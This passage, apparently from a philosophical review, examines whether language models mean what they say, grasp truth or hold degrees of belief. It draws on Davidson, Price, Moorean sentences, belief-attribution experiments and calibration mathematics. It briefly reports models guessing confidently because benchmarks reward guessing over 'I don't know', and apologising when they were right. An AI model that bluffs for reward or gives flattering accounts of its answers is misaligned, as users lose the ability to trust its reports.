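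A sceptic may reply that Lucy borrowed one name and learned many other words by handling the things they stand for, while a model trained on text would have to borrow all its words. It is not obvious why this should affect what "Peano" refers to, but it matters more to what the speaker grasps. If the model's words inherited their reference, its sentence about Peano would be true or false, which is much more than Bender and Koller allow. But the model could still produce a false sentence without having any idea of falsehood.

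Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue instead that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, which is how a concept relates to other concepts, and not mainly from reference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts that people do not base directly on perception. A student understands "prime number" when she can connect it with division, factors and the fact that 7 is prime and 8 is not, and text is a good source for such connections. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a model's architecture, data and training goal cannot settle what the model means, and that one has to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

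Conceptual role explains the meaning of "prime number" better than that of "coconut", because the relations among "coconut", "palm" and "milk" do not by themselves determine which fruit "coconut" refers to. Inherited reference can determine that, but it explains little about what a speaker understands, so the two replies work better together. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

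### Words without a speaker's intention

A philosopher can grant everything Mandelkern and Linzen say about Peano and still hold that a model's sentences mean nothing. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. A sentence that someone or something produces has a literal meaning on that occasion only if its producer has suitable communicative intentions.
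2. Language models cannot have such intentions.
3. Therefore, the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

A model's outputs would then be neither true nor false. The deflationary argument in the previous section would also fail, because a model using the equivalence schema would have nothing meaningful to substitute for p.

Hattangadi and Schoubye use ambiguous sentences to argue that meaning depends on the speaker's intentions. Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that she sees the animal. Everyone else can see that it is sporting equipment and takes her to mean that. Most people would judge that she has said something false, so her intention seems to settle what "bat" meant, even though her hearers reasonably understood it differently. Hattangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words, because an intention also determines which language's conventions apply.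 For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and about footwear in Canada. The intention need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita has a concept of the animal and that a thought containing this concept explains her words.

They give several reasons why models lack even these implicit intentions. Tokens often don't match meaningful units, and training rewards a model only for predicting tokens. They also say that the letters "bat" receive the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat is meant, so nothing inside the model could resolve the ambiguity.

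The claim about vectors is true only of the vector the network starts with. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) explains that a modern network then adjusts each word's representation to its context, so that "play" in "the children play" comes to differ from "play" in "theatrical play". The model could therefore be in one internal state when "bat" means the animal and another when it means the equipment, and the difference could affect whether it goes on to write about wings or wickets. This looks rather like the implicit intention that Hattangadi and Schoubye attribute to Sita. They can answer that nothing makes either state *about* bats. But then their argument depends, like Bender and Koller's, on how internal states come to be about things, and the point about intentions adds little.

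Mandelkern and Linzen accept that reference may require an intention, but only a very slight one, such as intending to take part in a linguistic community. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply with a case from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to her pet aardvark does not refer to the emperor when she calls the animal, so borrowing a name requires intending to keep its reference. This is a fair point about people, but it is less clear that models lack anything comparable, since a model can write a story about an aardvark called Napoleon and then answer a question about the retreat from Moscow without confusing the aardvark with the emperor.

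Others compare models to photocopiers. A copy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning even though the copier intends nothing. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that a copier preserves the meaning of a particular text, whereas a model produces new text and responds only to statistics. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar and statistics as English but very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writings would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours and give the same outputs.

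An externalist can accept this result. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid called "water" is not H2O. Its inhabitants might match us in everything inside their heads, apart from the water in their brains, and still mean something different by the word. Identical weights could likewise carry different meanings in models with different histories.

Hattangadi and Schoubye do not deny that people learn from chatbots. They think readers project an "ersatz meaning" onto the output, as they might onto an ant's trail in the sand that happened to spell a sentence. The comparison is weak because a chatbot, unlike the ant, can answer follow-up questions.

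### Indifference to truth

In Harry Frankfurt's account, a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt adds that the bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts, but does try to deceive them about "his enterprise". Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, divide the notion in two. Hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead people about what one is up to, while soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth. They think that ChatGPT clearly produces at least the soft kind:

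1. Text that a system produces without any concern for its truth is soft bullshit.
2. Developers train language models to produce text that looks like human writing, and this goal includes no concern for truth.
3. Therefore, what language models produce is soft bullshit, even when it is true.

The conclusion follows only if a system is indifferent to whatever its training goal leaves out. But a system can track something its goal does not include, as the example of the investor who cares only about her return showed. Post-training also rewards truthful answers, if imperfectly, and Mollo and Millière argue that it selects internal states that make factually accurate outputs more likely. Schüle doubts that post-training changes a model's semantic abilities much, because earlier models without it had similar ones. Even if he is right, the bullshit charge is about what influences the output,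 and post-training certainly does.

Hicks and colleagues could reply that a model can be sensitive to truth without caring about it. That is correct, but it makes the charge of "indifference" less damaging. In their *Correction* (2024), they say they are not confident that chatbots have any intentions. Something without intentions is indifferent to truth only in the way a textbook is, and people don't call a textbook bullshit for that reason.

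*Language Without Propositions* (2026) objects to comparing models with Frankfurt's bullshitter, because the bullshitter has a concept of truth. A copywriter who does not care whether a face cream works still knows what it would be for her slogan to be false, and she could write an honest one if she chose. So even if models were literally bullshitters, that would describe their attitude to truth and would not settle whether they grasp it. The paper tries to settle that question by arguing that models have no concept of truth to disregard.

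### Missing propositions

The paper starts from hallucinations, the fluent false statements that models sometimes produce. Bad training data explains some of them, but a model trained only on true sentences could still recombine their parts into a false one. The paper argues that a system can avoid falsehood systematically only if it represents truth, and can represent truth only if it represents propositions, which are the things that are true or false. On this view, models represent tokens rather than propositions, so they lack something that truth could apply to, and this is the main reason they hallucinate.

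Whether language models represent propositions depends heavily on what counts as representing one. *Language Without Propositions* requires a separate unit for each proposition, with a definite truth value or a probability of truth. Engineers must be able to find and change that unit without disturbing others, and training or design must link it to a checkable state of affairs. Models do badly by this standard. De Cao and colleagues corrected a model that gave the capital of Namibia as "Namibia" so that it answered "Windhoek", but the correction also made it less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia.

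That experiment is good evidence that models do not store facts in separate places, but much weaker evidence that they do not represent facts. *Language Without Propositions* says that current networks represent propositions in a form spread over many vectors, so its objection is to the format. We would still say that a person has beliefs about Namibia if a surgeon could not remove one without disturbing the others. Independence is also not obviously the right ideal. The paper takes it from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, which described a world of independent atomic facts. Wittgenstein later gave the idea up because he noticed that simple statements of degree exclude one another. For example, "the rod is exactly one metre long" excludes "the rod is exactly two metres long".

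The paper also appeals to Donald Davidson's principle of charity. Under this principle, an interpreter can attribute beliefs to a creature only if she can understand it as mostly right. The paper argues that models hallucinate too pervasively to meet this condition. The philosopher David Chalmers replies that people also give many wrong answers, and that models are consistently right on many subjects. The paper answers that a person makes mistakes against a background of beliefs she can justify, whereas a model produces true and false sentences by the same mechanism. But people also recall true and false things with the same memory, so a common mechanism does not rule out belief. Whether models are right often enough to meet Davidson's condition is an empirical question.

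### Seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, compare how people and models reach a judgement. They find that the two diverge at each of seven stages, which they label grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value. A person who judges that a bridge is unsafe, for example, may have seen it sway, know what makes bridges collapse, notice that she is unsure, and care who crosses it. A model, on their account, has only correlations in text. They argue more generally that generating text is a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens and whose links carry probabilities, and that this process draws true and false continuations from the same distribution without distinguishing between them.

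Describing a model's output as a draw from a probability distribution is accurate enough, but concluding from this that models do not track truth repeats the redescription fallacy. The output would be a draw from a distribution even if the network gave a continuation a high probability because it represented the claim as true.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues make claims that go beyond the graph. They say that models lack metacognition entirely, and that when a model writes "I'm not sure", there is no internal signal of doubt behind the words. Experiments on the inside of networks could show this to be wrong. The researchers also coin the term "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating claims, so that a user feels she knows something without having judged it. They think this harm persists even when the answers are accurate. It may well be real, but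 it concerns how people use answers, and a reader who trusts an encyclopedia without checking it runs some of the same risk.

### Models that see, act and get corrected

Many language models in 2026 accept images, run programs and search the web, and their developers have trained them on answers that a computer can check. The arguments differ greatly in how well they apply to such systems.

Shanahan's argument was always about the bare language model. He grants that it is more natural to speak of belief when a system regularly consults a trustworthy source and corrects itself. He also says that talk of belief would be less problematic for a system that formed hypotheses about a picture, verified them and learned from its failures. His reservations were about the systems of the time. A model that labels a picture "dog" may be responding to the kennel in the picture rather than the dog. SayCan,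 a robot that used a language model to choose among simple actions such as finding a sponge, had a tiny repertoire compared with what people do with language. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies that he ever took a reductionist view and repeats that "belief" becomes more appropriate as the systems grow more sophisticated.

Coding is an example of the change. Suppose a model writes a function for converting dates and states that it handles leap years. It runs a test, the function fails on 29 February, and the model rewrites it in response. The test result gives the model a standard outside itself, rather than a rater's opinion or a guess about what people would write. The correction usually doesn't last, because the model's weights don't change, so it may make the same mistake in a new conversation.

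Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems trained on form alone. They argued, for example, that a model trained on Java programs, without any record of what the programs do when they run, could not learn to execute them. Training that includes the results of running code supplies that record. Training on photographs similarly connects the word "coconut" to how coconuts look. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that a model receives an image as ready-made numbers and does not explore the world with a body. This does differ from human perception, but the numbers still depend on light that came from a coconut.

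Hattangadi and Schoubye can keep most of their argument even when pictures are added to the text. They stress that a network operates on vectors, and that nothing available to it indicates whether these encode words, proteins or the brain activity of a fish. But the argument now threatens to rule out meaning in people too. A neuron in the visual cortex also receives signals from other cells without any label for what they stand for, and people can still mean things.

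Training a model on checked answers weakens the charge that it is indifferent to truth, but only in subjects the checks cover. Hicks and colleagues say in their *Correction* that connecting a model to a database does not help, because the words in the database merely affect the probability of the next word. That reason is not enough, because good evidence also affects what an honest witness is likely to say.

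According to both recent papers, tools do not solve the problem. *Language Without Propositions* takes continued hallucination in systems with search and verification as a sign that the core defect remains, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that such additions make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". Continued errors are weak evidence for either claim, since people with good libraries also keep making mistakes. A sceptic would do better to ask whether, when the date function failed its test, the model recognised that its statement about leap years was false or rewrote the code only because a rewrite usually follows an error message.

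## The case that a concept of truth requires a grasp of error

A programmer whose date function fails on 29 February can conclude that the code needs changing and also that she was wrong when she said it handled leap years. A system might correct the code every time without ever concluding that it had been wrong. The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that a creature that cannot reach this second conclusion has no concept of truth and no beliefs. If he was right, a model could sort true statements from false ones perfectly and still have no concept of truth, because it might not understand that any of its answers could be wrong.

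### Davidson's argument from error

Davidson set out the argument in "Rational Animals", a paper of 1982, and kept returning to it for two decades. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, it must grasp that a belief can be mistaken, because things are a certain way whatever anyone believes about them.
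3. It can grasp this only if its experience or behaviour gives it occasion to apply the idea of a mistake.
4. Only communication with others about a shared world gives it that occasion.
5. Therefore, only a creature that has communicated with others has the concept of truth, or any beliefs at all.

Davidson supports the second step with an everyday case. Someone believes there is a coin in her pocket, reaches in and is surprised to find nothing. She now thinks her earlier belief was false, so she distinguishes what she believed from what was in the pocket. An animal that finds no food in the usual place can look elsewhere without having any thought about its earlier expectation.

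To explain the third and fourth steps, Davidson compares truth with distance. A person bolted to one spot could see which direction a tree was in but, he thinks, could not make sense of the question of how far away it was. Once she can move, she can sight the tree from two points and use the two angles and the length of the baseline between the points to calculate its distance, a method surveyors call triangulation. In the case of truth, the two viewpoints belong to two creatures, and language is the baseline that connects them.

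The triangle alone does not supply the concept of truth. Two lionesses stalking a gazelle already form a triangle, since each responds to the gazelle and to the other lioness, and Davidson thought that birds and fish do much the same. In passages quoted in *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg* (Price, 2026), he says that the triangle makes the idea of error possible when creatures that usually react alike react differently. Suppose two early humans have both come to cry out when a leopard is near. One day only one of them cries out, and no leopard appears. An onlooker would say that the one who cried out had made a mistake, and the two humans can now think so too. If they do, they have grasped objective truth. But they can think so only if they can tell each other what was supposed to be there, which takes language. Davidson concludes that thought and language develop together.

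Davidson also denied that a pupil has mastered a concept if she merely goes on as her teacher does, even if the teacher punishes every departure, because she may still have no idea that she could be wrong. Language models are trained by correction, so on his view a model could be corrected any number of times and give excellent answers without any idea of what a mistake is. He thought the difference between grasping a concept and following a routine shows up in behaviour, but he doubted that anyone could describe it without using words such as "believe" and "mean".

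### Mistakes without a second speaker

The fourth step is the easiest to attack. Ludwig imagines someone who thinks she sees a man on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer up, she sees only a small withered tree. Men do not turn into trees, so she has to give up one of her beliefs, and she sensibly concludes that the earlier one was false. Her own later view provides the second point of view. In *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, Ludwig (2020) adds the case of someone who relies on a calculation, runs into trouble, and rechecks it to find the mistake.

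Animals raise a different problem. Ludwig adapts an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a squirrel and barks at the wrong tree. The natural explanation is that the dog falsely believes the squirrel is up there. Davidson doubted that such explanations are literally correct, because a belief belongs to a dense web of other beliefs. Someone who believes that a squirrel is in an oak also believes that oaks are trees and squirrels are animals, and nothing the dog does shows that it believes either. Ludwig replies that this shows only that our words are too fine-grained for the dog's thoughts. Several descriptions of the dog's belief might be adequate without any being exactly right, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are both adequate though they assign different numbers to the same temperature.

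Roskies argues in *Davidson on Believers* that "concept of belief" has several meanings and that Davidson's argument fails on each. Psychologists often test for a demanding version of the concept by asking a child where a puppet will look for a toy that someone moved while the puppet was away. Most three-year-olds get the spoken version wrong, yet they plainly have beliefs, so the first step of the argument looks false on this meaning. On a much weaker meaning, the concept is only some sense of a world independent of one's thinking, and it is hard to see why that would require language. Roskies thinks the argument also fails on an intermediate meaning, an ability to attribute mental states. She concludes that the premises are all true only if the meaning shifts between them, in which case the conclusion does not follow.

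Non-verbal versions of the false-belief test pose a problem for Davidson. They appear to show that infants of about 13 months, who can barely speak, expect other people to act on false beliefs. Psychologists disagree about how much of the concept of belief an infant needs to form this expectation.

Davidson gave triangulation a second task, settling what a thought is about. A thought about a cow has many causes, including the light that reaches the eye and whatever produced the cow. If two people respond both to the cow and to each other, the causes of their responses meet at the cow. Claudine Verheggen has defended Davidson by combining the two tasks in a single argument. She holds that the two people fix this meeting point by recognising that they are responding to the same thing, and that this recognition already involves the concept of error. On her account, a walker who had never communicated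 with anyone would have had no definite thought about a man on a hillside, and so nothing to be wrong about.

Ludwig finds this ingenious but unconvincing. When two people watch the news together and gasp, the light from the screen, the signal from the studio and the event being reported are all common causes of their similar reactions, so adding a second person does not narrow the causes to one. He also suspects that the argument is circular. Verheggen's defence assumes that something publicly available must determine what a thought is about, and Davidson's grounds for that assumption include the claim that thought requires language, which the argument was supposed to establish.

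Much of this dispute concerns creatures without language, so it has little bearing on language models. The question about truth also depends on only part of Davidson's argument. A dog may have false beliefs without having a concept of truth, and a network could be in the same position even if its internal states met all of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for something like a belief. The second step of Davidson's argument therefore matters most here, and the objections do not undermine it. It is hard to see how anyone could understand what truth is without understanding that they might be mistaken.

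The claim that only conversation can teach this is much less secure. Even if it were correct, it would not clearly count against models. Ludwig points out that having a concept depends on what someone can now do with it, not on how she acquired it. Models also take part in something like Davidson's triangle when a user and a model both read a failed test result and respond to each other about it. Whether they triangulate in his full sense depends on whether the model can take the failure to mean that one of them was wrong.

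### Speakers who never disagree

Huw Price distinguishes three norms that govern what people assert. Suppose Ruth tells a friend that the last train leaves at 11.40. If she does not believe it, she breaks the norm of sincerity, and if she has no good grounds for it, she breaks the norm of justification. Now suppose she believes it because she read it on the railway company's website that morning, but the company has since moved the train to 11.10. She has broken neither norm, but what she said was wrong, and she will take it back when she finds out. Price attributes this to a third norm, the norm of truth, under which a false assertion is a mistake however honest and careful the speaker was.

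To show what this norm adds, Price imagines a community without it. Its members voice their opinions in what he calls "merely opinionated assertions", and he names them the Mo'ans after the initials. If one of them says that the train leaves at 11.40 and another says 11.10, each has reported an opinion, and neither sees a problem to resolve. They may criticise a speaker for lying or for having poor grounds, but not for being wrong. Price has also put the point in terms of what Crispin Wright calls faultless disagreement, in which two people differ and neither is at fault. The Mo'ans would treat all disagreements the way most of us treat disagreements about whether rhubarb is delicious.

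A Mo'an could master the equivalence schema and say "it is true that the train leaves at 11.40", but would only be repeating the opinion that the train leaves then. If so, the deflationary argument fails, because someone can master everything the schema allows and still lack the norm. A deflationist might answer that people who want to catch trains already have enough reason to correct one another, without any special norm. Price thinks our reaction to disagreement is more immediate than this, and that we feel something is wrong when another person contradicts us even if we have no train to catch.

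Richard Rorty argued that the difference between truth and justification makes no difference to what anyone decides to do. He also doubted that there could be any Mo'ans, because creatures that never tried to correct one another would not be making assertions, and nobody can justify a claim to herself without knowing what it is to justify one to others. Price accepts that the Mo'ans may be impossible but argues that this helps his case. If a community that lost the norm of truth could no longer make assertions, then the norm makes an enormous difference to practice. This is a good reply to Rorty, and it implies that a language model without that norm would make no assertions at all, rather than voicing opinions with an incomplete understanding of truth.

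Davidson thought that nobody could say how creatures in a triangle come to fill the gap between their reactions with the idea of error. Price also tries to explain this. He suggests that they begin to praise those who agree with them and blame those who do not. They would already have used praise and blame for other purposes, so they would only have to apply them to disagreement. This account describes behaviour that someone could look for, though Price does not offer it as a definition of truth.

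### How one might recognise a Mo'an

We cannot tell from a model's choice of words whether it is a Mo'an. Models often write "that is incorrect" or "I made a mistake", but the people who wrote their training text observe the norm of truth. A system that imitated those people would use the same phrases whether or not it treated anything as an error. An apology to a user is also weak evidence, since some models apologise even when they were right.

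Better evidence would come from cases in which a statement meets some of the three norms but violates others. Imagine that three people tell a traveller when the last train leaves. One lies but happens to name the correct time, another guesses correctly, and Ruth repeats the time a website gave that morning, which is wrong. A speaker with only the first two norms would find fault with the liar and the guesser but not Ruth. A speaker with all three would add that only Ruth's statement needs correcting, though she was not careless. One could then replace the timetable with a question of taste and see whether the model still corrects anyone.

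The model's own statements make a harder test. Suppose it has told a user that the train leaves at 11.40, has booked a taxi to the station for 11.20, and then finds the company's notice about the change. A Mo'an would simply have a new opinion and would voice it if asked. A speaker who recognised that the earlier statement was false would tell the user, who may be relying on it, and would also change the taxi. If a model traced the consequences of its error like this, unprompted, in many unfamiliar situations, it would be hard to argue that it had merely replaced one string of words with another.

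Blame hurts a person, and she remembers it, whereas a user's complaint leaves such a model's weights unchanged. A sceptic may still say, then, that the model has no stake in being right. But this difference concerns how the norm is enforced. We would not say that a person who was unhurt by blame and soon forgot it lacked the concept of truth, provided that she corrected her mistakes when she noticed them.

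### Telling a belief from a fact

Davidson thought people attribute false beliefs whenever they interpret one another. If a companion who normally uses "rabbit" correctly points at a hedgehog with its head hidden and says "rabbit", it makes more sense to think he has misidentified the animal than that he has changed what he means by the word. Someone who could not attribute a false belief would therefore lack a large part of the concept of error.

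In *Belief in the Machine* (2024; journal version 2025), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested whether language models can do this. They collected 500 true statements in ten subjects from reference works and altered each slightly to make a false version. For example, "QR codes were invented in Japan in 1994" became "QR codes were invented in the UK in 1994". They put all 1,000 sentences into 13 question templates and gave the resulting 13,000 questions to 15 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "undeterminable".

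The most revealing template was "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The correct answer is always yes, whether p is true or false. The models gave that answer 92.1% of the time when p was true, but only 54.4% of the time when p was false. When a user said she believed that cracking her knuckles would give her arthritis and then asked whether she believed it, GPT-4o replied that there was no way to determine this. When the false belief belonged to a third person, as in "James believes that p. Does James believe that p?", accuracy was 80.7%.

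Confusion about what the user wanted cannot fully explain the models' answers, because the question was worded just as oddly when p was true. Whether the models judged p to be true seems to have influenced their answers about what the user believed. In another example, the user said she believed, correctly, that Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. GPT-4o failed to confirm that she believed this, apparently because the award came after its training.

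This is a failure to make the distinction that Davidson's second step requires, between what someone believes and what is true. But the failure is not general, since a model with no idea of false belief should have done as badly with James as with the user. Post-training may explain part of the gap. Developers reward models for correcting users' mistakes, and a model with that habit might answer whether p is true when the user had asked something else. The results also give no direct evidence about whether a model can regard a belief of its own as false, because the "I" in these questions is always the user.

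Unlike a belief, knowledge cannot be false. Suzgun and colleagues found that models applied this rule unreliably, especially with nested statements such as "James knows that Mary knows that p", which implies that p is true. They also report that models were 92.1% accurate on tasks with a cue such as "I know" and 85.7% accurate on tasks without one, and they suspect that the models rely too much on surface wording. That suspicion may be too harsh, because an honest person who says she knows something gives her hearer some reason to accept it.

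All these figures are averages over models from 2024 or earlier, and they mix GPT-4o with much weaker systems such as the smallest Llama 2, so they are a poor guide to what the models of 2026 can do.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

More recent evidence comes from a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, since it often rains without a given person knowing, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that people present themselves as believing what they assert, so the second half of the sentence takes back what the speaker conveyed by asserting the first. A person who sees why the sentence is odd, and also sees that it could be true, distinguishes belief from truth while recognising that assertion connects them.

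Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on Moorean sentences, each with and without a chain of thought. Eleven were open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5. From each of 200 simple propositions, such as "the side gate is closed", they built a Moorean sentence, a contradiction ("the side gate is closed, but it isn't") and an unproblematic sentence ("the side gate is closed, but that's okay"). They told the model that a woman named Robin had sincerely made the statement and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the unproblematic sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often, which is the same order in which people rank them.

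The models might have memorised that strings ending in "but I don't believe that" are bad. To check this, Zheng and colleagues reworded the second half in some versions and inserted a harmless clause between the halves in others. With a few exceptions, the models accepted the new versions no more often than the original. The researchers then kept the original sentence but changed the situation. Robin's teacher now asks her to read a line from a worksheet aloud and add a comment. Robin reads out "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that", which is sensible in this situation.

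This raised acceptance of the Moorean sentence by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. Two controls show that the classroom setting does not explain most of the change. Acceptance of the unproblematic sentence rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. Acceptance of Robin's remark "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which she did not read from the worksheet, fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. Most of the models therefore responded to whether Robin was asserting the first half of a Moorean sentence or reading it out.

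### Speakers and listeners who do not match

Zheng and colleagues then asked how the models arrive at these judgements. They used a theory of communication in which a listener works out what a speaker's situation is by asking in which situations such a speaker would have said what she said. In their version, the speaker chooses among the things that her norms permit and prefers the more informative ones:

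probability of saying u in situation s ∝ A(s, u) ÷ (number of situations in which u is literally true).

Here A(s, u) is 1 if the norms permit the speaker to say u in s, and 0 otherwise. Suppose Robin is reading from a worksheet she knows is wrong. Of the four things she might say, the norm of reading permits only the plain statement and the Moorean sentence. In a simplified set of four situations, the plain statement is true in three and the Moorean sentence in two, so their weights are 1/3 and 1/2. The probability that she says the Moorean sentence is therefore (1/2) ÷ (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.6. The listener infers the situation by multiplying the prior probability of each one by the probability that the speaker would have said the sentence there.

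The researchers built 12 situations from the models' suggestions about why Robin might speak as she did. They asked each model to rate how likely Robin was to say each of four things in each situation and, separately, how likely each situation was given what she had said. If a model understood the Moorean sentence by reasoning about a speaker, the two sets of ratings should be consistent with each other.

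Most of the models were inconsistent between the two tasks. In one situation, Robin has evidence that something is true but a feeling stops her from believing it, as when someone has read the inspection reports on a glass skywalk and still expects it to give way. When the models acted as speakers and rated what Robin would say, most favoured "it is not safe", which matches her belief, and ruled out "it is safe, but I don't believe it is". When they acted as listeners and rated which situations a sentence was likely to come from, the same models often rated this situation as a likely source of the sentence they had ruled out. Without reasoning, listeners allowed between 2% and 34% of the situations they had excluded as speakers, depending on the model family. With reasoning, they allowed between 27% and 58%. Only three of the 12 models without reasoning, and one with it, were consistent throughout.

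The models' written reasoning suggests that they reached the answer in a different way. When the sentence was given without context, the model rejected it in 70% of the chains of thought by citing a rule about assertion or Moore's paradox. When the context made the sentence acceptable, the models usually reinterpreted it, for instance as a report of what some notes said. None of the 1,741 chains went from Robin's evidence and belief to what she was entitled to assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to know the paradox as a fact about certain sentences, not as a requirement on the speaker. They treat the chains as further behaviour, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it computed its answer.

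The conclusion fits the evidence about recall, but it's too strong as a description of what the models have learned. If they had learned a fact about the sentence itself, they would reject it wherever it appeared, but in the classroom test most of them accepted it when Robin was reading aloud. They seem to recall something closer to a rule about sincere assertion. They may have learned even the exception from text, since philosophers who write about the paradox point out that reading aloud removes the oddness.

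The mismatch between speakers and listeners also has a more charitable interpretation. A listener has to make sense of a strange remark once the speaker has made it. Most people would never say "the skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is", but if a friend said it, they would probably guess that she was frightened. The theory rules out this guess because it gives no weight to situations in which the speaker would not have used the sentence. The models did have other explanations available, such as that Robin was reading aloud or teasing someone. Still, the researchers collected these paired ratings only from models, so nobody knows whether people would do better. They also acknowledge that larger proprietary models may behave differently.

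One of the study's simpler tasks, which bears more directly on truth, was to say in which of the 12 situations each sentence would be literally true. When it reasoned first, Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest of the Qwen models, judged the Moorean sentence true in exactly the seven situations where the proposition was true and Robin did not believe it. To get this right, a system has to distinguish the state of the gate from Robin's belief about it. The task was easier than the one Suzgun and colleagues set, because the prompt stated both the fact and the belief, and neither conflicted with anything the model had learned in training.

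None of this shows whether a model observes Price's third norm. The Moorean sentence is odd because it violates the norm of sincerity, which the Mo'ans also have, so they would find it just as odd as anyone else does. Most models expect Robin to say what she believes, even against her evidence, but this doesn't test the third norm either, because it may only be a correct prediction of how people talk. An experiment on the third norm would need a case in which Robin looks carefully at the gate, sincerely says that it is closed, and later finds that the latch had not caught. A Mo'an would not think she had anything to take back.

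## Whether a model's confidence is a degree of belief

A language model can write that it is 80% sure a gate is closed, just as a person might. If the number expresses a degree of belief, the model has a state that comes in degrees and can be mistaken, which is much of what the sceptics deny. But the number might only reflect how people usually write, or what kind of answer training rewarded.

### What training makes a probability match

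Suppose the question "Can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?" appears many times in the training text. A fraction q of the writers answer "yes" and the rest answer "no". If the network gives "yes" a probability of p and "no" the remaining 1 − p, its loss is −ln p whenever the text says "yes" and −ln(1 − p) whenever it says "no". On average, then,

expected loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

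The slope of this curve is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is negative when p is below q, zero when they are equal, and positive when p is above q. The loss is therefore lowest when the probability the network assigns to "yes" matches how often writers say it (p = q), whether or not anyone can see the wall from the Moon.

Suppose 70% of the texts repeat the myth. A network that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. The loss would be 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 3.23 at 0.01, which is closer to what an astronomer would believe.

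In real text, the context also helps predict what comes next. If 95% of trivia lists affirm the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and only 10% of astronomy books do, the best prediction for "yes" is 0.95 after a page of trivia and 0.10 after a page of astronomy. A network might represent the wall as invisible from the Moon and still predict "yes" after the trivia. Its output probability would then reflect the kind of document it was given, whereas a person's degree of belief doesn't usually change with the magazine she is holding.

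Matching the text brings a model close to the truth where writers are mostly right, but it doesn't eliminate errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that next-token training leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For an unknown birthday, the model can do no better than spread its probability over the whole year, and the program that selects tokens then prints one of the dates. A person with credences spread so thinly would say she didn't know. So even if the base model's probabilities are reasonable as credences, the sentence it produces doesn't express them.

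Post-training replaces the loss with a reward, and this changes what the probabilities match. Suppose the evidence favours answer A over answer B by 70% to 30%, and a correct answer earns one point. A model that answers A with probability p can expect 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p points, so it does best by answering A every time, whereas under the loss it would do best by giving A a probability of 0.7. A probability near 1 may then show only which answer earned more reward. In the Great Wall example, raters who know the facts push the probability of "yes" towards 0, and raters who believe the myth push it towards 1.

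Ordinary grading also discourages models from admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score nothing, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so "I don't know" is the better response, while an answer with a 95% chance has an expected score of 0.5.

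### Calibration and what it leaves out

Researchers usually judge confidence by its calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if 80% of the claims she gives 80% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level. Suppose 50 of 100 statements are true. Anne gives every statement 50% confidence. Ben gives 90% to 50 statements, of which 45 are true, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 are true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Anne has told us nothing about which statements are true.

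The Brier score separates them. The version used here is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so a lower score is better. (The version in Herrmann and Levinstein's work is 1 minus this.) Anne is off by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25. Ben is off by 0.1 on 90 statements and by 0.9 on 10, so he scores

(90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.09.

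Suppose a third forecaster, Carla, sorts the statements just as Ben does but gives 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. She is overconfident, and her Brier score is slightly worse than Ben's, at about 0.098. Anne is better calibrated than Carla, but Carla is far more informative, because Anne's confidence doesn't vary with the truth at all. Calibration alone, good or poor, is therefore weak evidence about whether a forecaster tracks the truth.

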